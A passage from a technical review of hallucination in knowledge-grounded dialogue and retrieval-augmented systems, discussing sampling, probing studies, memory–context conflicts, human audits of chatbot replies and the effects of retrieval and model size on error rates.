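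This suggests that a model is most likely to confuse neighbouring items in the middle of a long ranked list. It should be fairly unlikely to make this mistake with Ireland, which is near the top of a list of the British Isles. However, these answers came from transplanted states, so they don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

### Drawing the less likely word

Systems that draw words at random can leave out the least probable ones. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced a widely used way of limiting the draw, called nucleus sampling. The system sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set V whose total reaches a chosen threshold p:

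Σ_{l∈V} P(l) ≥ p

It then divides each remaining probability by that total, so that they add up to 1, and draws from the set.

Suppose again that "second" has a probability of 0.85 and the wrong word, "largest", has 0.15. With p = 0.9, "second" doesn't reach the threshold alone, so the system also keeps "largest" and will choose it about 15% of the time. With p = 0.6, "second" reaches the threshold alone and the system excludes "largest". In general, the system keeps the wrong word whenever the right one has a probability below p. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual setting, which is high enough to keep "largest" in this example.

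A low threshold helps only if the right word is the most probable. If "largest" had a probability of 0.7, a threshold of p = 0.6 would remove "second", and the reply would be false every time.

Other settings, such as temperature, also change the odds. The system divides all the scores by the temperature t before turning them into probabilities. Setting t to 0.5 in the example raises the probability of "second" from 0.85 to 0.97. If the system applies the temperature first, this is enough to exclude "largest" even at p = 0.9.

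### Four conjectured causes

Dziri and colleagues found that most of the chatbots they tested hallucinated even more than the people whose conversations the chatbots were trained on. They conjectured four causes, which they explicitly left for others to investigate.

The first cause is exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word of a human-written reply from the human's own preceding words. In use, it predicts each word from those it has already generated, which may include mistakes. If it has wrongly written "Ireland is the largest", it is likely to continue with something that fits the largest island, so one mistake can lead to several false statements.

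Dziri and colleagues also suspect maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the model to make the human replies as probable as possible, even when the snippet doesn't support them. If six in ten replies include something unsupported, an ideally trained model will reproduce that proportion. This explains why a model would copy the faults in its data, but not why it would produce them more often than the data does. It also explains additions better than altered facts, because opinions and personal remarks made up most of the unsupported material in the datasets.

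Sampling may also cause errors. Dziri and colleagues conjecture that models often give the correct reply the highest probability, but sampling selects a different one. Their experiments used nucleus sampling with p = 0.6, which removes the wrong word in the 0.85 example. Sampling could still have caused errors where the probabilities were closer. If the right word had a probability of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45, either could be sampled.

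The last is bias that the model learned from internet text before it was fine-tuned for conversation. A tendency to write "the largest" would be an example.

### What a probe can detect

Researchers often look for traces of an error inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal values. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* with Llama 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on three tasks: summarizing news articles, describing restaurants from lists of attributes, and replying in Wizard of Wikipedia conversations using a sentence of knowledge.

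One dialogue error closely resembles the Ireland error. The snippet defined a "turkey" in bowling as three consecutive strikes, but the model replied that it takes four.

Annotators marked the smallest stretch of text that would need to change to make each reply faithful. They found at least one error in 70% of the 924 dialogue replies, but this figure doesn't measure how often errors normally occur, because CH-Wang and colleagues chose prompts and sampling settings to produce many good and bad replies.

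The team also made artificial errors. For dialogue, they kept a human reply and edited its snippet so that the two no longer matched. In one case, Elvis Presley is one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century in the reply, but among the least well known in the edited snippet.

The simplest probe estimates the chance that token i belongs to an error:

p(error at i) = σ(w·hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at one layer of the network. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The best version combined information from every token in the reply and every layer.

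On dialogue, the detector reached an F1 of 0.94 at identifying replies that contained an error, compared with 0.89 for a human expert. Random guessing tuned to the data scored 0.79, so the useful range was only 0.79 to 1. The expert was better at finding the exact words at fault, scoring 0.84 against the detector's 0.81.

Results depended heavily on whether the errors were natural or artificial:

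| Errors in training | Errors in test | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Artificial | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural | Artificial | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Artificial | Artificial | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Probes trained on artificial errors did worse on real ones in all three tasks. Replacing "second-largest" with "largest" in good replies may therefore be an unreliable way to study rank errors. In a test on artificial news errors, altered facts were harder to detect than unsupported additions at every layer.

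The paper answers the question in its title with "Yes, they do", but a successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain information that correlates with errors. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose words, or that the information is related to the cause of the error. The signal might even appear after the mistake, as the model processes what it has just written, a possibility CH-Wang and colleagues raise themselves.

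Two of the team's other results call for caution. Probes trained on one task did poorly on the others, so they may have learned peculiarities of each dataset. And when the team fed the finished replies to Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, probes on those models worked about as well. Those models hadn't written the replies, so their probes can't have been detecting the process that produced the errors.

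Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give another reason a probe might seem to detect falsehood. They asked two models factual questions without source text and sorted the wrong answers by how strongly each depended on the subject of the question. A wrong answer about an obscure person was often a guess, but a model might also say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together.

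Detectors identified the guesses with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93 on the Llama model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For errors based on strong associations, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. If "largest" comes from a strong association with islands, such a detector may well classify it as ordinary recall.

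### Errors despite knowing the answer

A model can also misstate a fact that it is able to recall correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated such errors from those caused by a lack of knowledge. They asked a model each question six times and counted the answer as known if all six attempts were right. Then they asked again with a different prompt. The three models they tested gave wrong answers to roughly 4% to 14% of the known questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt.

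Models changed facts even when the new prompts weren't misleading. After an instruction to give truthful and accurate responses, one model changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Another changed the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. These examples came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so Dziri and colleagues' conjecture about sampling can't explain them. The format may have caused part of the change, because the first round of questions included three worked examples and the second only one.

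Some of the errors came with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in several ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions still counted as certain. A remedy that picks out uncertain replies would miss these errors.

Unlike a probe, the next test changed what the model did. Simhi and colleagues averaged the internal states behind correct answers (F) and behind wrong ones (H), and added a multiple of the difference to the model's state E as it answered:

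E′ = E + α(F − H)

The number α sets the strength of the push. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the push corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly. Most of the known-answer errors remained, which suggests that a single average direction captures only part of the problem.

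All of these questions were closed-book, so the models had no source text. *HACK* therefore shows that models don't always use a fact they have access to, but in these tests the fact was in the models' memory, whereas a snippet puts the correct fact in the input.

### When the snippet and memory disagree

Experiments on open conflict usually give a model a false statement and see whether the model repeats it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models this way in *Memory vs. Context?*, for example by telling them that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the remembered answer to 30% of the questions about capitals, 58% of those about official languages and 7% of those about company headquarters. The low figures are partly due to small models, which often had no correct answer in memory.

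Larger models relied on memory more often. That was the right choice here because the supplied statement was false, but it would cause an error if the snippet were correct and the model's memory were outdated or mistaken.

A fact's familiarity also affects whether a model follows the context, though less consistently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when a model could draw on both its remembered answer and the context, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a fact's popularity cut the odds of following the context by 31% to 40%. Fouilhé and colleagues saw a similar effect for the frequency of country names in 17 of their 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

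The wording of the question could matter more than either. In one model, asking in question-and-answer form or beginning the answer with "Of course" changed how often the model answered from memory rather than from the context by 95 percentage points. It is therefore hard to say that any model has a fixed tendency to follow the context.

In a closer match to the Ireland error, the passage is correct but the reply departs from it. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in two parts of Llama-2-7B, the attention heads and the feed-forward layers. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some, called copying heads, help reproduce words from the passage. Feed-forward layers transform each token's state separately, and researchers associate them with stored knowledge.

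*ReDeEP* scores the use of the passage by how closely the reply resembles the words each attention head attended to. It scores the use of memory by how much a feed-forward layer changes the predicted words. In hallucinated replies, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had lower passage scores than in other replies, and the later feed-forward layers had higher memory scores. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right material, but the model lost that information before choosing its words.

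The passage score is partly circular, since a reply that departs from the passage will resemble it less. The interventions are better evidence. When Sun, Zang and colleagues disturbed the copying heads or amplified the later feed-forward layers, truthful replies became less probable, and the effect was larger than when they altered other heads and layers. This shows that those parts affect whether the model replies truthfully, but it doesn't prove that a naturally occurring error began there.

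The effect of an attention head can also depend on how the false information is presented. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off single attention heads in Gemma-2b. Removing one head raised the probability of a false answer about a capital by 0.11 when the false claim was one bare sentence, but lowered it by 0.13 when a fluent paragraph supported the claim. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

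Combining more changes could also weaken the effect, even when each change helped on its own. In one test, altering the three best heads raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but altering ten raised it only to 0.14.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a simpler account from Minder and colleagues, who found a single direction in one layer that controls whether a model relies on its context or its memory. However, they had first fine-tuned their models on a task that required choosing between the two, so an ordinary assistant may not have such a simple control.

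We know a little more about when the model chooses between the remembered answer and the supplied one. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into word probabilities, and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This doesn't rule out an earlier choice, because the logit lens is less reliable in early layers, as *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out.

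A correct reply can hide the same reliance on memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) considers a model that recalls an answer from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it, without having used the document to construct the answer. If someone later updates the document, the model may keep giving the old answer while citing the new page.

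## What people find when they check replies against the source

Researchers measure how often replies depart from their sources by having people compare the two. The main study of this kind for the three standard datasets is an audit by Dziri and colleagues, who checked the replies of three chatbots and the human replies used to train them. The rate of unsupported content in the human replies was more than 60%, but this is not a rate of factual error, because unsupported content can still be true.

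### The audit of the human replies

Two students with a background in linguistics classified 200 random replies from each dataset's training set. The table shows their results. The shares of generic replies come from *FaithDial*, where Dziri and colleagues later published them.

| Class | Meaning | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly unsupported | The snippet supports none of the content | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
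| Partly unsupported | The snippet supports only some of the content | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Faithful | The snippet supports everything, and the reply suits the conversation | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Uncooperative | The snippet supports everything, but the reply doesn't suit the conversation | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Generic | The reply has no factual content | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

In one exchange, a user who can't find a job talks about going back to school to become a counsellor and asks, "What do you do?" The wizard replies uncooperatively, with a definition of marketing.

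The first two rows add up to 62.0% for Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% for CMU-DoG and 63.9% for Topical-Chat. Dziri and colleagues had already removed the Wizard of Wikipedia replies for which the wizard selected no sentence, so the wizards who wrote the 62.0% had each selected a sentence and then gone beyond it or ignored it.

The two students agreed closely on these classes, with a kappa of 0.89 for Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 for CMU-DoG and 0.83 for Topical-Chat. Dziri and colleagues then had four crowdworkers, who had passed a test and a trial round, label 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. Their kappa was lower, at 0.75, and they found unsupported content in 74.4% of the replies. A random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between the students' rate and the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers probably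 used a different standard for what counted as unsupported. A still larger audit for *FaithDial* found a rate of 71.4%.

In *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues link unfaithful replies to long snippets, which are harder for people to search and understand. The audit only partly supports this. Wholly unsupported replies are much rarer in Wizard of Wikipedia, which has the shortest snippets, but they are more common in CMU-DoG than in Topical-Chat, even though CMU-DoG's snippets are shorter. When wholly and partly unsupported replies are counted together, the rates for the three datasets are almost the same.

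### Unsupported but not necessarily false

The annotators also recorded the function of each reply, such as stating a fact, asking a question or disclosing something personal. Disclosure, which covers opinions, feelings and experiences, accounted for 50.9% of the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. In one example, the snippet describes the usual plot of time-travel stories, and the wizard names a Harry Potter book as a favourite version of time travel.

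Without the disclosures, the 62% for Wizard of Wikipedia falls to about 30% of all replies. That 30% includes irrelevant questions, acknowledgements of unsupported claims, and factual statements that happen to be true. In a CMU-DoG conversation about *The Social Network*, one worker correctly mentions that Justin Timberlake is in the film. The annotators counted the reply as a hallucination because the snippet covers only the start of the plot.

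In another study of Wizard of Wikipedia, Sun and colleagues had three experts check human replies for factual accuracy, using Google instead of the snippet. The experts rated 98% of the replies as factual on topics that also appear in the training data and 95% on new topics. The audit covered different replies, and an opinion presumably passes a check for factual accuracy. Even so, the large gap between the 62% unsupported in the audit and the 2% to 5% not factual here shows that the two checks measure different things.

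The audit can't show how many replies contradicted their snippets, because it has no class for contradictions. A wizard who changed "second-largest" to "largest" would be in the same class as the Harry Potter fan. *TRUE* (2022) reports that an earlier version of BEGIN, the scheme that Dziri and colleagues adapted, had a label for contradictions.

People sometimes distort a source in ways that resemble a superlative error. *FaithDial* reproduces a conversation in which, according to the snippet, surfable waves occur mainly in the ocean, but also in lakes and rivers. The original wizard wrote that such waves are "primarily found in the Pacific ocean". Adding "Pacific" narrowed the claim to a single ocean, which the snippet doesn't support.

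### The chatbots' replies

The same two students then judged 200 replies from each of three chatbots on each dataset. GPT-2 received the snippet and the conversation as a single text. DoHA, built on a model called BART, processed them separately. CTRL was GPT-2 with control codes that steer it towards objective, supported statements.

| Replies by | Wizard: wholly or partly unsupported | Wizard: wholly unsupported | Wizard: faithful | Wizard: uncooperative | CMU-DoG: wholly or partly unsupported | Topical-Chat: wholly or partly unsupported |
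|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 62.0% | 19.7% | 24.1% | 8.5% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 66.0% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 39.6% | 12.7% | 7.1% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 31.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, 62.0% of the human replies were at least partly unsupported, compared with 81.2% of GPT-2's. GPT-2's share of wholly unsupported replies was 46.3 percentage points higher, while its share of partly unsupported ones was lower, at 15.2% compared with 42.3%. Dziri and colleagues write that GPT-2 amplified *full* hallucination by 19.2%, but that figure is the percentage-point rise in the overall rate. Humans typically combined a fact from the snippet with a personal remark, but GPT-2 often left out the fact. Given a definition of cinematography, for instance, it claimed to have been doing photography for over 15 years.

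Eight of the nine chatbot rates are higher than the human rate for the same dataset, but the samples are too small to rule out chance in all eight cases. With 200 replies on each side, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. GPT-2 exceeds the human rate by more than that on all three datasets, and DoHA does so only on Topical-Chat. CTRL's rate on CMU-DoG is half a point above the human rate, a difference of one reply.

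The human and chatbot replies also come from different conversations, since the human ones are from the training data and the chatbots' are from the test data. The size of the increase also depends on who labels the replies. The students' 62% is the fairer human baseline because the students also judged the chatbots. With the crowdworkers' 74.4% as the baseline, GPT-2's excess on Wizard of Wikipedia would shrink to about 7 points and DoHA would do better than people.

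CTRL had by far the lowest rate of unsupported replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its replies there were uncooperative. Most of these copied much or all of the snippet without adapting it to the conversation. Only 19.5% of its replies were faithful and suited the conversation, compared with 24.1% for humans. In their unsupported replies, GPT-2 and DoHA mostly added personal remarks, while CTRL, which had learned to avoid first-person pronouns, mostly added factual statements. Its lower overall rate is therefore weak evidence that it altered fewer facts.

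One of DoHA's errors was an unsupported comparison. In a chat about the film *Mean Girls*, the user praised Rachel McAdams's performance, and DoHA agreed that "she was better than Mark Waters!" The snippet names Waters, who directed the film, but doesn't compare him with any of the actors.

### Are the data or the models to blame?

In their audit paper, Dziri and colleagues conclude that both the datasets and the models contribute to hallucinations. In *FaithDial* they put more weight on the data, arguing that better models alone can't solve the problem because a model that learns to imitate unfaithful replies will repeat their faults. Sun and colleagues blame the training objective for encouraging blind imitation, so the data and the training method share responsibility.

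The audit rules out the explanation that the chatbots only copied the habits of their training data. They would then all have had roughly the human rate, but after training on the same Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, their rates ranged from 36% to 81%. GPT-2 and CTRL are the closest comparison, because CTRL is the same model with control codes added, so something other than the data must account for most of the 45-point gap.

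The audit can't show how much the data contributed, because every chatbot in it learned from faulty conversations. Measuring that would require training one model twice, on faithful and unfaithful versions of the same conversations, and comparing the results. The corrected replies in *FaithDial* later made this possible. The audit also can't explain why GPT-2 did worse than people. Dziri and colleagues suggest that unsupported patterns are easier to learn than supported ones, but an annotator who sees only the finished reply can't tell whether an error came from imitating the training data, from something the model had memorized or from an unlucky draw during decoding.

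### Studies that sort errors by type

Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Path Hunter*, separated two kinds of error. They used OpenDialKG, a set of conversations about films, music, sport and books that draw their knowledge from a graph of short facts, such as "The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl". They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these conversations and collected 1,500 replies, 300 from each of five decoding methods. Three trained annotators saw each reply with the conversation and the supplied facts, and judged it by majority vote.

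A reply counted as extrinsic if it brought in something that the nearby facts in the graph didn't support, and intrinsic if it wrongly connected things in the graph. The ranges below cover the five decoding methods, and the averages give each method equal weight.

| Error in the reply | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | 17.7–28.3% | 22.6% |
| Intrinsic only | 2.0–7.0% | 4.3% |
| Both | 1.7–5.0% | 3.5% |

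About 30% of the replies contained an error, and about a quarter of those had an intrinsic one. The model usually erred by naming the wrong entity. In a conversation about Roald Dahl, for example, it named him as the author of *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which H. G. Wells wrote. The human replies in OpenDialKG may have contributed to this, since 54.8% of them mention entities that neither the conversation nor the closest facts support.

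In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) divided the errors into eight types and studied 800 replies from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same conversations. The most common error was an entity that resembled the expected one but had no support in the graph, such as someone closely connected with the right person. This error appeared in about 12% of replies on average, nearly half of the replies with errors. The model misused the supplied facts in 2.3% to 9.6% of replies, depending on the decoding method. A few errors resulted from wrong entities earlier in the conversation.

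These two studies don't show that altered facts are rare. Suppose the graph records Ireland as the second-largest of the British Isles, and the reply gives that rank to Iceland. If Iceland doesn't appear in the nearby facts, the error counts as extrinsic, even though it contradicts the graph. The reply "Ireland is the largest of the British Isles" has the right entities but the wrong rank, and definitions that focus on entities don't clearly cover that error.

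In a more detailed pilot study by Sun and colleagues, three experts labelled 200 replies that BART wrote for Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, judging whether each was relevant and factually correct. BART wrote these replies without a snippet, so the study can't show how often a model misreports one.

| Result | Share of replies | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual statement | 11.5% | "Deer hunting is illegal in the United States." |
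| Wrong entity, such as a time or place | 9% | *Jane Eyre* was published in 1891 (it was 1847) |
| Ambiguous statement | 3.5% | Rap lyrics are often delivered "in rhyme or in punctuation" |
| Out of context | 14.5% | A history of football, when the user asked how many teams are in the NFL |
| Confusion of similar knowledge | 6.5% | Leonardo DiCaprio as a classical composer |
| Non-specific knowledge | 6% | "I don't know, but I do know that", followed by a general fact |
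| Other weaknesses | 16.5% | Mechanical, repetitive or without any knowledge |
| Acceptable | 32.5% | |

Sun and colleagues group the first three rows as intrinsic hallucinations, which make up 24% of replies, and the next three as extrinsic, which make up 27%. The false claim about DiCaprio counts as extrinsic, so 24% probably understates how often BART was wrong. The smaller rows also represent few replies, since 9% is 18 replies and 6.5% is 13.

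The same caution applies to the cardiology answers in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4, a much newer model, wrote them without seeing the guidelines, so their errors aren't misreadings of a source either.

### Larger models with a source

Some recent studies give larger models the source text and have people check the answers against it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected answers to questions with reference passages, some of them tens of thousands of characters long. The answers came from Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7b and an unnamed commercial model released in 2024 with more than 150 billion parameters. Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, supplementary, not mentioned or contradicted, and each answer received the most serious label given to any of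 its sentences.

Of the 3,224 answers, 35% were unfaithful. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-2's 81.2%, because Chen and colleagues studied single questions instead of conversations and deliberately looked for errors. They kept only questions for which the commercial model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, so the 35% isn't an ordinary error rate. It also combines answers that contradict the passage with answers that add something the passage doesn't mention, so it can't be compared with the split in *Neural Path Hunter*.

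The filter would tend to remove questions whose answers get a ranking slightly wrong, because an answer that only changes "second-largest" to "largest" shares nearly all its words with the correct one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may under-represent subtle errors like this.

*FaithBench* (2024) covers summaries rather than dialogue, from ten larger models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its annotators marked the exact words at fault. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that FaithBench's label "unwanted" covers both contradicted and unsupported information, while "benign" is for information missing from the article but supported by world knowledge. The true but unsupported remark about Ireland's rank in Europe, which Dziri and colleagues would count as a hallucination, would be benign under these labels.

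These summaries come from 75 articles chosen because automatic detectors often disagreed about their summaries. That makes the benchmark useful for testing detectors, but it can't show how often models make mistakes on ordinary articles.

### What annotators agree on and what they miss

Annotators find some of these judgements difficult. In *FaithBench*, agreement was low on "benign" and on "questionable", the label for unclear cases. Das and colleagues rejected 21% of the crowdworkers' submissions for poor quality. When Chen and colleagues tested their annotators after two rounds of training, individuals were right about 77% of the time. Labels that two annotators agreed on were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long passages made the task harder, and they collected up to six labels for each answer.

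Kappa scores also depend on how common errors are. If P₀ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Suppose two annotators agree on 94% of replies. If each calls half the replies faithful, chance agreement (Pₑ) is 0.5 and κ is 0.88. If each calls 95% faithful, Pₑ rises to 0.905 (0.95² + 0.05²) and κ falls to 0.37. The audit's high kappas are partly due to its datasets containing many faithful and many unfaithful replies.

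Agreement between annotators is harder to measure when systems make fewer errors. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated 100 replies from a retrieval system in everyday use, and the average faithfulness score was 4.78 out of 5. The scores hardly varied, so there were few differences between replies for the annotators to agree or disagree on. To find enough errors to classify, studies of such systems need either much larger samples or a way to pick out suspicious replies first.

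Selecting which replies to check also biases the findings. In the cardiology study, an automatic verifier flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines. The human audit confirmed 284 of them as true hallucinations and attributed 235 to verifier errors. A single run of the verifier detected only 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, so the mix of confirmed errors partly reflects what the verifier could detect.

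People also find more errors when they have a list of error types to check. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts assessed answers to scholarly questions. Without a list, only one to three of them mentioned any specific kind of hallucination, and one caught a false citation only because the expert's own name was wrong in it. With a list, five experts identified false citation details. None of the dialogue studies listed wrong ranks or changed comparison sets as error types, so their annotators may have missed some.

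## What changes when retrieval, model size or decoding is varied

An audit of finished replies shows how often they go wrong. To find out why, researchers have to change one part of a system, keep the rest the same and count the errors again. Shuster and colleagues did this with retrieval, using Wizard of Wikipedia conversations on topics not covered in the models' training.

All the models in their test used BART to generate replies. One relied only on knowledge stored in its parameters, while the others searched Wikipedia first. Researchers from the same lab judged 100 replies from each model. They saw the conversation, the human's reply with its source sentence, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. They counted false statements and mixtures of ideas as hallucinations, even if the reply matched that passage.

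| Model | Passages | Hallucination | Contains correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The drop from 68.2% to 17.0% or less is too large to be chance, and retrieval must be responsible because the generator is the same. In a separate test on new topics, however, the top five retrieved passages included the human's source sentence only about a third of the time, so the models must often have used other true sentences.

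The smaller differences are less certain. With 100 replies per model, RAG-Token's rise from 17.0% to 21.5% could easily be chance. FiD-RAG's rise from 7.9% to 19.8% is harder to dismiss, since a gap at least that wide would appear by chance less than 2% of the time.

### Why more passages can hurt

FiD, short for Fusion-in-Decoder, has two parts. An encoder reads each passage zⱼ together with the conversation x, without seeing the other passages, and turns them into a list of vectors, one for each token. The system then joins the k lists end to end:

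H = [Enc(z₁, x); Enc(z₂, x); …; Enc(zₖ, x)]

The decoder writes the reply from H and can draw on any passage for any word. Unlike the two RAG methods, FiD doesn't weight the passages by their retrieval scores, so the decoder receives the 25th-best passage in the same way as the best. Training doesn't use the scores either, so the retriever never improves. Shuster and colleagues solved this by training a retriever inside a RAG model and then moving it to FiD, a combination called FiD-RAG.

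At each step, the decoder divides its attention among the vectors in H. Vector i, with relevance score sᵢ, gets the share

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The retrieved passages share the decoder's attention, so each added passage takes some from the rest. Suppose each passage is a single vector and the right one scores 3 points higher than each of the others. It gets 83% of the attention among 5 passages but only 46% among 25. A real decoder has many attention heads and can learn to favour the right passage more strongly, so these percentages only illustrate a tendency. The extra passages also come from further down the ranking, where there are more near misses.

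Shuster and colleagues tested more numbers of passages with an automatic score, Knowledge F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the sentence the human used. These are the results on new topics:

| Model | 1 passage | 5 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD-RAG | 23.0 | 25.5 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| RAG-Token | 23.8 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| RAG-Sequence | 24.3 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 |

The number of passages varied only when the models replied, not during training, so this comparison isolates its effect. With more passages, Knowledge F1 fell for FiD-RAG and RAG-Token, which blend passages as they write. It hardly changed for RAG-Sequence, which produces a whole reply from each passage separately. The blending therefore seems to do more harm than the extra text. Knowledge F1 is an indirect measure, though. Like other word-overlap scores, it barely changes when a reply alters a rank,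 and it is low for a true reply based on a different source sentence.

Whether another passage helps also depends on how good the search is. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at one or two documents with its own strong retriever, and at about three with ColBERT, another neural retriever. With BM25, a weaker keyword search, accuracy was still improving at five. The paper suggests that a second document may supply an answer missing from the first, but only adds noise if the first already contains it.

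In recent systems, the number of passages often makes little difference over a moderate range. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash between 1 and 20 documents, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference stayed between 41% and 46%, with the best results at 5 and 10. That system also ranked documents by trustworthiness, which probably reduced the effect of bad ones. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) reported that gains leveled off at ten passages. On two of its datasets, scores then fell sharply because the model began to return blank answers rather than false ones. Moving the most relevant of 100 passages to the beginning and end of the list didn't help.

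### The right sentence against a retrieved one

Shuster and colleagues mainly compared retrieval with no source at all. Santhanam and colleagues compared good sources with worse ones. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia and gave each one three kinds of snippet:

- the sentence that the human wizard had used, known as the gold snippet
- the top sentence from a nearest-neighbour search of Wikipedia, which looks for the sentence whose vector is closest to the conversation's
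- the top passage from DPR, a neural retriever, out of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

They also used three decoding methods, which made 36 combinations and, with 100 conversations, 3,600 replies. Three crowdworkers rated each reply for how well it suited the conversation and how much it needed checking. The team dropped replies that scored below 3 out of 5 on either, which left 1,869. The workers then judged by majority vote whether each remaining reply made up information that was in neither the conversation nor the snippet.

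The table averages the hallucination rates over the three decoding methods.

| Snippet | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 19.5% | 14.6% | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.4% | 19.2% | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| DPR | 37.6% | 30.9% | 26.5% | 26.8% |

The largest model, GPT-2 XL, shows the sharpest contrast. With nucleus sampling, it hallucinated in 3.2% of replies when it had the gold snippet, 28.0% with the nearest-neighbour sentence and 27.0% with the DPR passage. Each figure rests on few replies (3.2% is 2 out of 61, and 27.0% is 14 out of 52), but sampling error alone can't plausibly explain such a wide gap.

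The labels are a bigger worry because the crowdworkers clearly disagreed a lot. Their agreement was only 0.21 for hallucination and 0.15 for factual consistency, on the same scale as kappa. As with kappa, a low error rate also pulls the score down.

Random labeling mistakes would tend to shrink a difference between two snippets rather than create one. If the true rates were 0% and 30% and one label in ten were wrong, the measured rates would be 10% and 34%, a gap of 24 points instead of 30. The DPR rate is also higher than the gold rate in all 12 combinations of model size and decoding method. The direction of the result is therefore believable, although the exact percentages aren't.

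Santhanam and colleagues later had three in-house annotators judge 584 replies from the smallest model, all written from gold snippets with nucleus sampling. Agreement rose to 0.80 for consistency and 0.86 for hallucination, so people can evidently make these judgements reliably. The annotators found 14% of the replies inconsistent with their snippets. None of the replies were written from retrieved text, so this set can't confirm the comparison.

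The experiment isolates the effect of the snippet, since the generator and the decoding method stay the same, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the retrieved snippets. DPR searched with only the last turn of the conversation, a practice that Shuster and colleagues found harmful. The generator then received only the first 64 tokens of the result, which could cut off the relevant part. The filter also removed more of the replies based on DPR, so about 40% of them reached the final check, compared with 65% of those based on gold snippets. And if DPR returned something off topic and the model used a true fact from memory instead, the reply still counted as a hallucination, so some of the 27.0% may be true.

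### Model size

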